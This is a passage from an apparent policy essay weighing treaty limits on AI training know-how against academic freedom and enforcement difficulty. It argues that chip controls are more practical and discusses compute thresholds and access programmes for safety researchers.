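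One objection to restricting this research by treaty is that it would limit academic freedom. Research on efficient training also helps universities with small budgets, reduces electricity use and makes models available in languages that large companies neglect. A regulator would have to decide which papers on optimizers or number formats are dangerous before anybody knows how well the methods work at scale. Anthropic's critics complained about a similar problem, since it is hard to separate frontier development from the rest of AI research. A bad decision under a treaty would be more serious, because it could end a line of research or send someone to prison, whereas a company's bad decision affects users of one product.

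MIRI could reply that governments already restrict some research on nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens, and that academic freedom doesn't include a right to endanger everyone. This is a good reply if efficient training brings extinction closer. People who think that risk is remote have little reason to accept the loss of freedom, so the disagreement is mostly about the danger.

Limits on training know-how would also be hard to enforce. Inspectors can count chips, which are expensive and come from a few factories, but they have no similar way to track ideas. An experiment at the speedrun's record speed cost less than a dollar in early 2026, and no inspector could find every such experiment. Agents make enforcement harder because a secret programme that once needed dozens of researchers might now need one person and a downloaded model, which leaves fewer people who might inform on it.

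But small experiments may be less of a threat than this suggests, because they can't reveal methods that help only in large models. Limits on chips would therefore hold back some of the most important research without anyone having to police ideas. A legal ban could also discourage people from publishing, funding or making a career of the remaining research, even if a few continued in secret. The MIRI team acknowledges that technical progress could make the agreement less effective and that the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

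### What could still be limited

Withholding the knowledge in minimal codebases is no longer realistic. Trying to suppress it would mostly hurt people who follow the rules, including safety researchers who need a cheap, well-understood model for their experiments.

Know-how about large clusters is easier to withhold, because much of it is unpublished and people learn it by running expensive machines. Secrecy at the laboratories and limits on their agents can slow its spread. But agents are getting better at this work too, as Mirendil's run shows. Withholding the knowledge also hinders O'Brien's team, which needs it to do safety research on large models.

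Anthropic could reduce that drawback without dropping its limit. It already lets organisations apply for access to Mythos for useful work in cybersecurity and biomedical research. A similar programme could let safety researchers who train models use the best available agent to analyse chip performance. Deciding who qualifies would be difficult, since faster training code is as useful to a competitor as to a safety group. The programme would also give Anthropic more of the power its critics object to, unless an independent body ran it or reviewed the company's decisions.

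New discoveries are easier to keep secret than old ones. If a laboratory finds a much more efficient method and doesn't publish it, a small team may need years to find it independently. Outsiders then can't study how models trained with that method behave, or check whether safety techniques still work on them. The laboratory could partly make up for this by letting outside researchers examine such models under an agreement that protects the method.

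Controlling chips remains the most practical way for governments to limit general-purpose models, because it still works when everyone knows how to train one. High limits would hinder safety research relatively little. The largest run in *Alignment Pretraining* took 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP, so even MIRI's treaty would only have required that run to be monitored, and Karvonen's and Minder's runs would not have needed monitoring. Lower limits would catch more of the dangerous specialised models, but a cap low enough to stop a run of 10^20 FLOP would also prohibit most of the safety experiments now done on a single rented server.
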